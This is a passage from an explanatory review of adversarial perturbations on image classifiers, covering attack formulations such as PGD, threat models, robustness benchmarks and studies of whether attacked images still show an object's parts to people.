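# What adversarial image perturbations leave intact: object parts, their arrangement and the classifier's label

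## What does it mean for an attack to change the label but not the parts?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of the thing in it. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the picture that someone has chosen to make the classifier return a wrong name, often a change too small for a person to notice. Take a photograph of a bicycle. An attacker adds a faint pattern to it, and a classifier that labelled the original correctly now outputs "bird". A person who looks at the altered photograph still sees wheels, a frame, a saddle and handlebars, each where it belongs. Freitas, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *UNMASK*, use this bicycle to motivate a defence that compares an image's label with its parts. (It is an illustration, not a result: their experiments leave the bicycle class out.)

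The attack changes the label but, in some sense, leaves the parts unchanged. In what sense they are unchanged depends on who or what looks for them and on the attacker's goal.

### How an attacker builds the perturbation

To a computer, a colour photograph is a list of numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, which makes 150,528 values, each between 0 and 255. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic to produce one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the label. This procedure doesn't require the network to find a wheel before it outputs "bicycle".

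The arithmetic depends on the network's weights, a large set of numbers that are adjusted during training. For each training image, the training program computes a loss, L, which measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is near 0 when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls toward 0. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that the loss depends on. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. Training repeatedly uses the slopes for the weights to change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

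An attack runs the same calculation on the picture instead. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) explains that the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. If the slope at some pixel value is positive, brightening that value makes "bicycle" less probable; if it is negative, darkening does. The simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step, changing every value by the full permitted amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of each slope matters, because every value has the same limit and the attacker has no reason to stop short of it. A purely linear score shifts by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. In a deep network, the slopes change as the picture changes, so a single large step often works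 poorly.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built both their attack and their defence on it. One step reads:

new image = clip( current image + α · sign(gradient of L at the current image) )

Here α is the step size, and "clip" replaces any value that differs from the original by more than ε with the nearest permitted value.

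One value in the bicycle photograph starts at 120, and ε is 8, so it may end anywhere from 112 to 128. With a step size of 2 and a slope that stays positive, it moves to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth step would take it to 130, but clipping returns it to 128. If the slope then turns negative, the sixth step takes it down to 126. A value that starts at 250 has less room to rise, since no pixel value can exceed 255. Each step updates all 150,528 values at once, each according to the sign of its own slope.

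Mądry and colleagues used PGD with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8 to train a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture was reasonable, though the details of how one runs PGD turned out to matter a good deal in practice.

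### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that claims about a defence are not scientific without a threat model, because nobody can say which experiment would refute them.

Goals come in two forms. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. With x for the photograph, y for its true label, f for the classifier and δ for the perturbation, the attacker tries to

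maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

and succeeds if the label of x + δ is anything other than "bicycle". In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label t in advance, say "bird", and tries to

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

and only "bird" counts as success. Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, write the problem the other way round: find the smallest δ that produces the wrong label. The first version fixes a budget and asks whether the label holds. Theirs asks for the price of a wrong label, which is the more useful form here, since "the label is easier to change than the parts" is at bottom a comparison of two prices.

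The choice of goal also affects how strange the result looks. An untargeted attack on the bicycle may well end at "motorbike", and that label would still mostly fit the parts, since a motorbike also has wheels, a saddle and handlebars. The bird example makes the mismatch clearer because a bird has none of these parts.

Attackers differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the model and every defence around it. A black-box attacker can at most submit pictures and read the model's answers. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its weights. Freitas and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier but nothing about the defence. From here on, "gray-box" has this narrower meaning.

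This narrower gray-box attacker is controversial. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They regard success against such an attacker as a bare minimum, and not as evidence that the defence will withstand later attacks. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography under which designers assume that the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only something, such as a key, that the defender can easily replace. They ask for an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defence under test.

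An attacker who lacks the model can train a substitute, compute a perturbation on it, and try that perturbation on the original. A perturbation is said to transfer when it works on a model other than the one it was made for. Transferred attacks can be much weaker than direct ones, so a model tested only against them can look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unattacked images correctly. Seven-step PGD with a budget of ε = 8 reduced this to 50.0% when computed on the network itself. The same attack reduced it only to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when computed on a copy trained on ordinary images alone.

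The permitted changes usually take the form of a perturbation budget in some norm, a measure of the size of δ. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the l2 norm is the root of the summed squared changes, and the l0 norm is the number of values changed. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists the budgets in common use: 8/255 in l∞ and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. (The fractions arise because many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 and "ε = 8" are the same budget.)

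These norms allow different kinds of changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an l2 limit of 0.5 lets the attacker change all of them by about 2.3 units out of 255, or just one by about 127. An l∞ limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can't change one value more by changing others less. An l0 limit restricts only how many values the attacker changes, so each of those can be set anywhere in the valid range.

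None of these formulas has a term for a wheel or any other part. The norm is a stand-in for "the picture still shows the same thing", and it works only while ε is small. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move every value by more than half the full range can turn any photograph into uniform grey, which would leave no bicycle and no parts. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-limited attackers are a poor match for real ones. They defend the practice because it is exact, and because a model that fails against such a restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against a freer one. That is a fair defence for claims about labels, but a claim that the parts are intact needs a condition that refers to parts.

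### The standard defence and the standard test

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked versions of its training images. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as two nested problems, in which the outer one chooses the weights that minimise the average, over the training data, of the largest loss that any permitted δ can cause, and the inner one finds that largest loss. In practice, the training program runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images under their correct labels. For example, the photograph with the pattern that made the model see a bird is still labelled "bicycle" in training. The program then repeats these steps with the new weights, against which the old pattern may no longer work.

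Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, because every training step contains an attack, and it usually lowers clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unattacked images. The network that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% clean accuracy with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy on images attacked under a stated threat model, was 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. These results were impressive in 2017, when they were reported.

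A stronger attack can only lower a network's measured robust accuracy, so a weak attack can make the network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated figures to two weaknesses of plain PGD. The first is its fixed step size, which stalls the attack if badly chosen. The second is its use of cross-entropy. When the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this failure without changing any of its labels or making it harder to fool.

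Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss unaffected by rescaling. The other two are FAB, an existing white-box attack, and Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes up to 5,000 queries. They tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from published papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, or all but one with a version that takes slightly more computation. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

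AutoAttack has since become the usual test for defended classifiers, partly through RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives figures for RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with changes of at most 4 units in 255. One wide residual network scored 69.6% on clean images, 48.4% under PGD with 100 steps and 42.4% under AutoAttack, so PGD alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by six points. Even a stronger model, of the Swin-B type, lost about a third of its correct answers under AutoAttack, falling from 79.1% to 53.1%.

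All of these numbers are about labels. AutoAttack has no objective that involves parts such as a saddle or a beak, so a model's AutoAttack score doesn't measure what happens to them. In its standard form, AutoAttack is also not an adaptive attack on a system that pairs a classifier with a check on parts.

### Three senses of "the parts are preserved"

An object part is a nameable component of an object, such as a wheel or a beak. The arrangement of the parts is their positions, sizes and connections. Many systems record only the parts, not their arrangement. A part detector is a model that finds and names object parts, marking each with a box or by its pixels. Freitas and colleagues' detector treats each part independently of the others, and their defence then compares lists of part names. An assembled bicycle and the same bicycle taken apart could therefore yield the same list.

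A semantic constraint requires an attack to keep some meaningful property of the image. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the example of an American stop sign. Its octagonal shape is part of what makes it a stop sign, so an attacker who bends it into a circle has arguably made a different sign rather than fooled the classifier. The researchers write the constraint with a function S that returns the shape of the object in an image, and a change from x to x′ is legitimate only if S(x) = S(x′). For the bicycle, we can use a function P that returns its parts, and the constraint becomes P(x + δ) = P(x).

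P is difficult to specify because someone or something has to look at the perturbed picture and report its parts, and there are three very different candidates for this role.

In one sense, the parts are preserved if people who look at the perturbed image x + δ still find the wheels, the saddle and the handlebars. This depends only on the picture and on human eyesight. NIST's account of attacks on image classifiers includes a similar condition, that humans still recognise the original class.

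Another way to judge whether the parts are preserved is to use a part detector that the attacker ignored. In this gray-box setting, the attacker computes δ against the classifier alone, and the detector then receives the same perturbed pixels. If the detector still finds wheels and a saddle, the parts are preserved in this sense. Whether it errs depends on whether the perturbation transfers to it from the classifier.

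The remaining candidate is a part detector that the attacker also targeted. Here the attacker looks for one δ, within one budget, that gives the wrong label and also corrupts the report on parts. A natural way to do it is to add the two losses together, with a weight λ on the second:

maximise L_label(x + δ) + λ · L_parts(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker may aim only to remove the wheels from the reported parts. To pass a consistency check, which tests whether the label and parts can belong to the same object, the attacker must also make the report list a beak, wing and tail to match the label "bird". The parts are preserved in this sense only if no permitted perturbation δ can corrupt the report. A person looking at the photograph may still see an intact bicycle.

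Freitas and colleagues claim that an attacker can change the label with subtle changes to pixels, but will find it much harder to change all the parts at the same time. Defences that check labels against parts rely on this asymmetry. The claim is plausible because changing the label only requires one score to overtake another, whereas changing the parts requires several detected parts to disappear and several others to appear, within the same limit of 8 units per value. A change that hides the saddle may do nothing to produce a beak.

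But the number of outputs an attack must change does not measure its difficulty, so the claim has to be tested by experiment. PGD can follow the gradient of a sum of losses just as it follows the gradient of one. The attacker can adjust 150,528 values and has perhaps a dozen parts to corrupt. Also, if a detector uses the same internal features for "bird" to detect the beak, wing and tail, a single change to those features could raise its scores for all three.

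The three senses need different tests. When a person judges the parts and ε is small, the claim is close to true by construction, because researchers chose such budgets in the hope that people would notice nothing. When a detector that the attacker ignored still reports the parts correctly, the perturbation did not transfer to it, but the 86.0% and 50.0% figures from CIFAR-10 show that this may imply little. When the attacker also targets the detector, the claim is a conjecture that no perturbation within the budget fools both the classifier and the detector, and only an experiment that tries hard to find one is informative.

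## When do the parts remain visible to a person?

An attacker could most directly stop a person from finding an object's parts by blending them into the background, such as a bicycle's saddle into the wall behind it. We can use simple arithmetic to calculate how large a perturbation this requires under each norm, but not whether people still see a bicycle afterwards. Some experiments on that question have contradicted what most researchers expected.

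### The price of erasing a part

Pixel values here range from 0 to 1, and the contrast c of an edge is the difference between the values on its two sides. For example, a saddle with value 0.3 in front of a wall with value 0.6 has an edge of contrast 0.3.

Under an l∞ budget, the worst that the attacker can do to this edge is to raise every saddle value by ε and lower every wall value by ε. The difference shrinks by 2ε, so the edge keeps a contrast of at least

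c − 2ε

With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker can weaken a strong edge but not remove it. The saddle's edge keeps a contrast of about 0.24, and removing it would take ε = 0.15, roughly 38/255, however small the saddle is. The attacker can erase an edge anywhere in the picture if its contrast is below 0.063, such as that of a black saddle in front of a dark hedge. The attacker can also add a new edge with a contrast of up to 0.063 anywhere, for example on a plain wall.

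Under an l2 budget, a part's size also matters. To blend a part into its surroundings, the attacker changes each of its n colour values by c, which gives the perturbation an l2 norm of c√n. A part of 10 by 10 pixels has 300 colour values, so erasing it at c = 0.3 requires an l2 norm of 0.3 × √300, or about 5.2.

| Square part of contrast 0.3 | Values to change | l2 price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 pixel | 3 | 0.52 |
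| 3 by 3 pixels | 27 | 1.6 |
| 10 by 10 pixels | 300 | 5.2 |
| 57 by 57 pixels | 9,747 | 29.6 |

A perturbation budget of 2 is enough to erase the 3 by 3 part but not the 10 by 10 one. Using the whole budget on the larger part would reduce its contrast from 0.3 to about 0.18. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 is slightly too small to erase a single pixel with a contrast of 0.3.

An l0 budget limits how many values an attacker can change but not how much each can change. The attacker can therefore overwrite any part that has no more values than the budget allows, whatever its contrast. A budget of 27 values is enough to turn a 3 by 3 pixel part of an RGB image from black to white.

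These are worst cases. An ordinary attack changes the image wherever that raises the classifier's loss, and erasing the saddle may raise it less than other changes of the same size. But a person may lose sight of a part before its edge has disappeared completely, or may see the edge and mistake it for part of something else.

### Small changes that make a different picture

A limit on the norm would still serve its purpose if no change within the budget ever altered what people see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, went looking for changes that do. Their invariance-based adversarial examples reverse the usual attack. With f and x as before, and O for the label that people give (O stands for "oracle"), such an example x* satisfies

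f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

The picture now shows something else, but the classifier still gives the old label. People must also be able to give x* a new label, so merely ruining the image doesn't count.

The researchers worked with MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their program took a digit, say an 8, and searched the training images of all other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations and shifts. If the match was a 3, the program found the pixels where the two images differed and grouped them into clusters. It then copied subsets of these clusters from the 3 into the 8, looking for a small change that would turn the 8 into a 3. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit on the size of the change.

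Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The l0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, with an average change of about 26 pixels. Under l∞, the program succeeded on 21% of digits at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4, while the researcher working by hand succeeded on 26% and 88%. Everyone agreed on the label for 98 of the 100 unmodified digits.

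A digit's parts are its strokes, and here the strokes changed. The contrast formula helps to explain how this can happen under l∞. A white stroke on black has a contrast of 1, which an attacker can reduce to no less than 0.2 at ε = 0.4. But the attacker can also draw a new stroke on the black background with a contrast of 0.4, twice what may be left of the old one. People then read a different digit, even though the old strokes are still present in the pixel values.

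Defended classifiers did worse on these images than an undefended one. When the l0 attack had changed the human label, an ordinary network gave the new label 80% of the time, compared with 38% for a network designed to withstand l0 changes. Another defended classifier has been proven to label at least 87% of test images correctly under any l∞ change of up to 0.4, but its labels matched people's on 12% of the 50 hand-made images. The proof is sound, but "correct" in it means the original label, even if the change has turned the digit into a different one.

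Choosing a smaller ε doesn't solve this problem. As long as the norm ranks changes differently from people, some change that matters will be smaller than some change that doesn't. A classifier that withstands only changes smaller than the one that matters can still err on the harmless one, and a classifier that withstands both will ignore a change that matters. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a distance without this fault would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, since one could use it to label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour. Presumably, a distance that always reflected changes to parts would likewise amount to a perfect part detector.

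The MNIST budgets are about ten times the usual ones for photographs, and digits have few strokes, so the percentages are weak evidence about objects such as bicycles. The misalignment does occur in photographs, though. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which an l2 change of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. They also cite work in which an l∞ change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain print. At that budget, an edge of contrast 0.3 keeps at least 0.17, so the cat's bold outlines must survive. A person might now reasonably call the picture a shower curtain, even though all the cat's parts could still be present and in order.

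### Perturbations that sway people

Tramèr and colleagues set out to change what people see. Most attackers target a classifier, and their perturbations may or may not affect people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues computed perturbations against ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. They used a large l∞ budget, which let each pixel value change by up to 32 out of 255. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

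People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on the originals. Noise alone could explain that, so the researchers also tested each perturbation upside down, which preserves its strength but breaks its fit with the image. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people did worse with the perturbation the right way up than upside down. In another test, neither of the labels offered was correct. For example, people saw an aeroplane perturbed toward "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's target class more than half the time, so the perturbation biased their choices toward that class as well as degrading the picture.

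When ε is 32/255, a perturbation can reduce an edge's contrast from 0.3 to about 0.05, so the budget was large enough to alter object parts. Elsayed and colleagues noticed broken-up object edges, strengthened edges and changed textures, but this was an informal observation that they did not test. They also report that the perturbations generally don't change the label given by a person with unlimited time. This suggests people could still find the parts if they had time to look, though hardly anyone could check a picture for ears and tails in 63 milliseconds.

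Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and cut the budget to between 2 and 16 units in 255. In one of their experiments, 389 people compared pairs of pictures made from the same photograph. For example, they might see an omelette perturbed toward "cat" beside the same omelette perturbed toward "truck", and have to say which looked more like a cat. At the smallest budget (ε = 2), they picked the picture perturbed toward the class named in the question on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network that had not been used to make the perturbations picked it on 85.3% of trials.

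The effect on people was small but reliable, and it grew with ε. When participants had to label single pictures, they made few errors even at ε = 16, and Google DeepMind (2024), where several of the researchers work, writes that people still see the original class clearly. At ε = 2, an attacker can draw new edges with a contrast of at most 0.016, which is too faint to add convincing cat ears to a picture of an omelette, so the perturbation can at most suggest a cat.

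Edge-like structure may be what makes a perturbed image suggest the target class to people. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which apply small local filters across the image, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which relate every patch of the image to every other. People more often judged the self-attention images to be the better likeness of the target class. The self-attention perturbations contained more edge-like structure, much of it along edges already in the photograph. Across trials, people's choices correlated only weakly with the amount of this structure (0.16). Slightly changing an existing contour is different from adding a part, and the study offers no more direct evidence about parts.

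Forced choices may reveal little about what people see. Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people can reliably anticipate a machine's label for an adversarial image. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. They attributed the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers, and found that it fell to near chance once they controlled for such factors. The paired design partly addresses this objection, because people chose differently from the same pair when the question changed. But it still measures resemblance, and someone can find one omelette slightly more cat-like than another without seeing a cat, or any part of one, in either.

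### Perturbations that change what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained a far stronger effect by computing perturbations on adversarially trained networks. They perturbed 224 by 224 pixel photographs with PGD under an l2 budget, then showed them for 200 milliseconds each to 119 people, who chose from nine answers: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

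In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph at a perturbation budget of 30. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from a normally trained network had almost no effect on people. The supplement shows similar effects at a budget of 20 when people had up to 800 milliseconds, so the short viewing time does not explain the result.

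Gaziv and colleagues call an l2 budget of 30 low because random noise of that size barely affects people's accuracy. Their error rate was 13.4% with the noise and 11.6% without it, and two natural photographs typically lie about 130 apart. By the standards of attack research, however, 30 is large. The researchers' own project page gives budgets of up to 3 as typical. Spread evenly over the picture, a perturbation of 30 changes every value by almost 20 units in 255, and even the largest perturbation that an l∞ budget of 8/255 permits at this image size has an l2 norm of only about 12. As the table of required budgets shows, 30 is also enough to completely erase or paint in a part of 57 by 57 pixels, which could well be a dog's face.

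So the parts may well have changed, but Gaziv and colleagues asked only for the name of the animal. They also perturbed some pictures toward two classes at once, such as frog and bird. The perturbation often combined recognisable features of both animals rather than placing them side by side. This suggests that it added or reshaped parts, though the evidence is the researchers' own inspection of the pictures.

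Perturbations computed on a normally trained classifier had almost no effect on people's answers, even at a budget of 30, but those computed on an adversarially trained one changed most people's answers. The claim that attacks leave object parts intact is therefore safest for undefended classifiers. Defenders who make a classifier more robust should expect more of the attacks that still succeed to change something a person can see.

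The same thing can happen at a standard budget. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255, a record at the time. It misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three people then classified those attacked images and were right about 64% of the time on average. Each of them did at least 21% worse than on the unattacked versions.

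Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of its four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images, about 7% of the whole test set. For 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong label as the classifier. The researchers call these images "deceptive" and say they clearly show an object of the wrong class. They call the other invalid images "ambiguous", because the original object is no longer perceptible and no other has clearly replaced it.

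If these descriptions are right, AutoAttack added features of a new object in the deceptive images and destroyed those of the old one in the ambiguous images. This is consistent with the contrast formula. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, and an animal's whole head may be a few pixels that differ only faintly from the background. The perturbation can erase edges with a contrast below 0.063 and add new ones just as faint. In a large, sharp photograph of a bicycle, most of the important edges have much higher contrast than that.

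However, the 7% is based on only three human raters, and Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that all three belonged to the research team. The images had also fooled an unusually robust classifier, and Gaziv and colleagues' result suggests that such images would be visibly changed. The share is probably much lower for an undefended classifier, because an attack on it can succeed with a pattern that means nothing to people.

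### Whole objects and parts

Studies from 2025 and 2026 provide further evidence, though they did not test whether people could see the parts. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a study in which 330 people judged whether images had been tampered with, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The researchers introduced 8/255 to participants as an example of a highly perturbed image. Hiding the tampering is a stricter requirement than keeping the parts visible. People who can't tell that a photograph has changed can still see its parts, but someone who notices a faint pattern all over a bicycle may also find every part of it without difficulty.

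Other researchers tested whole-object labels. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images generated near the boundary between two classes and used to steer individual people's answers. This worked best for pairs such as bird and monkey, or crab and insect. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports on 60 people who chose between two categories for 1,008 generated images, each designed to make two robust classifiers disagree. On images designed to split other pairs of classifiers, each of the study's four robust classifiers predicted people's answers better than chance, but less well than other people's majority answers did. The same was true of 17 further models from RobustBench. Adversarial training may bring a classifier's weak points closer to those of human vision, as Gaziv and colleagues found, but it leaves a considerable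 gap.

The remaining recent work is less relevant to this question. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) concerns brain scans from regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. *SCOOTER* (2025) is a protocol in which people judge whether images look modified after attacks that are not limited to perturbations of small norm.

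None of these studies measured whether people could still recognise an object's parts. The closest they come is Elsayed and colleagues' informal list of edge and texture changes, Veerabadran and colleagues' measure of edge strength, and Bartoldson and colleagues' division between deceptive and ambiguous images. Whole-object labels are a poor substitute because they can mislead in both directions. A person will still say "bicycle" after an attacker has erased the saddle, because the wheels and frame are enough. Another person, given 200 milliseconds and nine possible answers, may say "bird" even though they could have pointed out a dog's ears and paws in the picture. A direct test would give people time to mark the parts on attacked and unattacked versions of the same photographs, then compare the marks.

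## Why can the label change when the parts do not?

Training only lowers the loss, so a classifier can come to depend on any pattern of pixel values that tends to accompany the right label, even one that doesn't belong to a part of the object. An attacker who changes such a pattern may change a bicycle's label while leaving its wheels and saddle intact. Researchers disagree about what these patterns are, but they can use simple arithmetic to explain how very small changes can have such a large effect.

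### Many small changes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = w·x + b

Suppose that a positive score means "bicycle" and a negative one "bird". The fast gradient sign method moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight, which changes the score by

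w·δ = −ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = −εmn

where m is the average absolute weight and n the number of values. The size of each change stays at ε however large the picture is, but the total effect grows with n.

The bicycle photograph has 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average absolute weight is 0.001 and the starting score is 3, a perturbation with ε = 8/255 lowers the score by 0.031 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.7. The new score is about −1.7, so the label changes to "bird".

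Suppose the attacker instead erases the saddle, a square of 57 by 57 pixels with a contrast of 0.3. This changes 9,747 values by 0.3 each. Even if all the weights there are of average size and have the sign that suits the attacker, the score falls by only 2.9 and the label remains "bicycle". In this toy classifier, a faint pattern over the whole picture lowers the score more than erasing an entire part, but only if the pattern matches the weights. If the attacker moves each value up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.012.

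Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25. A perturbation of that size leaves white strokes on black with at least half their contrast, and people can still read the digits. The perturbation is the sign of each weight, and a person looking at it can't easily tell that it is related to 3s and 7s.

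"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposes that deep networks fail because designers build them from nearly linear pieces, which are easy to train. One deep network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training it on attacked digits cut the error rate to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another.

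That is good evidence that the direction of a perturbation matters more than its size, but weaker evidence that deep networks behave linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption. Many deep networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were right, a photograph and its attacked version should lie in the same region, but they did not, and the network was less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum of tiny effects shows how a faint pattern can outweigh a part, but it is not a full account of deep networks. It also doesn't explain why training would spread the weights over patterns that mean nothing to people.

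### Useful patterns that people can't see

Such patterns may simply be good evidence for the label. That is the argument of Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

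E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. In other words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still points to the right class after the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

E[min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but doesn't meet the second for any γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can make the feature point to the wrong class on average.

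If a feature f is a weighted sum of pixel values, an l∞ attack of size ε reduces its usefulness from ρ to ρ − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose two features each have a usefulness of 0.5, and ε is 8/255. If the absolute weights sum to 5 for the first feature and 100 for the second, their usefulness under attack is 0.34 and −2.6, respectively. Nothing in ordinary training favors the first feature over the second.

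Robust features and object parts are different things. The blue sky behind a bird could be a robust feature, and a black saddle in front of a dark hedge could be a non-robust one because the attacker can erase it. As Ilyas and colleagues put it, a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) tests whether non-robust features are real evidence or just quirks of one network, using a training set that looks mislabelled. For each training image, the researchers chose a wrong class t, computed a small perturbation that made a normally trained classifier output t, and relabelled the perturbed image as t. For example, a photograph of a dog with a faint pattern for "cat" became a training example of a cat. They then trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it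 on unperturbed photographs with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, wrong class fixed for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog in the training set has the label "cat", so a classifier that relies on muzzles and paws would call ordinary dogs cats and score below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The new classifier reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary photographs. The random version is harder to interpret because a perturbation can slightly alter robust features too, and a follow-up by Goh found that a classifier could gain a small amount of accuracy from those changes.

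Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. A classifier trained normally on these images had substantial robust accuracy, while one trained on images rebuilt using a normally trained network's features had almost none.

The results also suggest why perturbations transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on images perturbed against one network, a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those images. A part detector trained on similar photographs could well pick up some of the same non-robust features as the classifier.

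But non-robust features can't explain every attack. Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that don't transfer between classifiers and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept the counterexample. They claim that non-robust features are enough to make a classifier vulnerable, not that they are the only cause.

### Texture and local shape

Some of the evidence that classifiers use is visible to people, who give it less weight. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 such images to people and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs). Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for a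 ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

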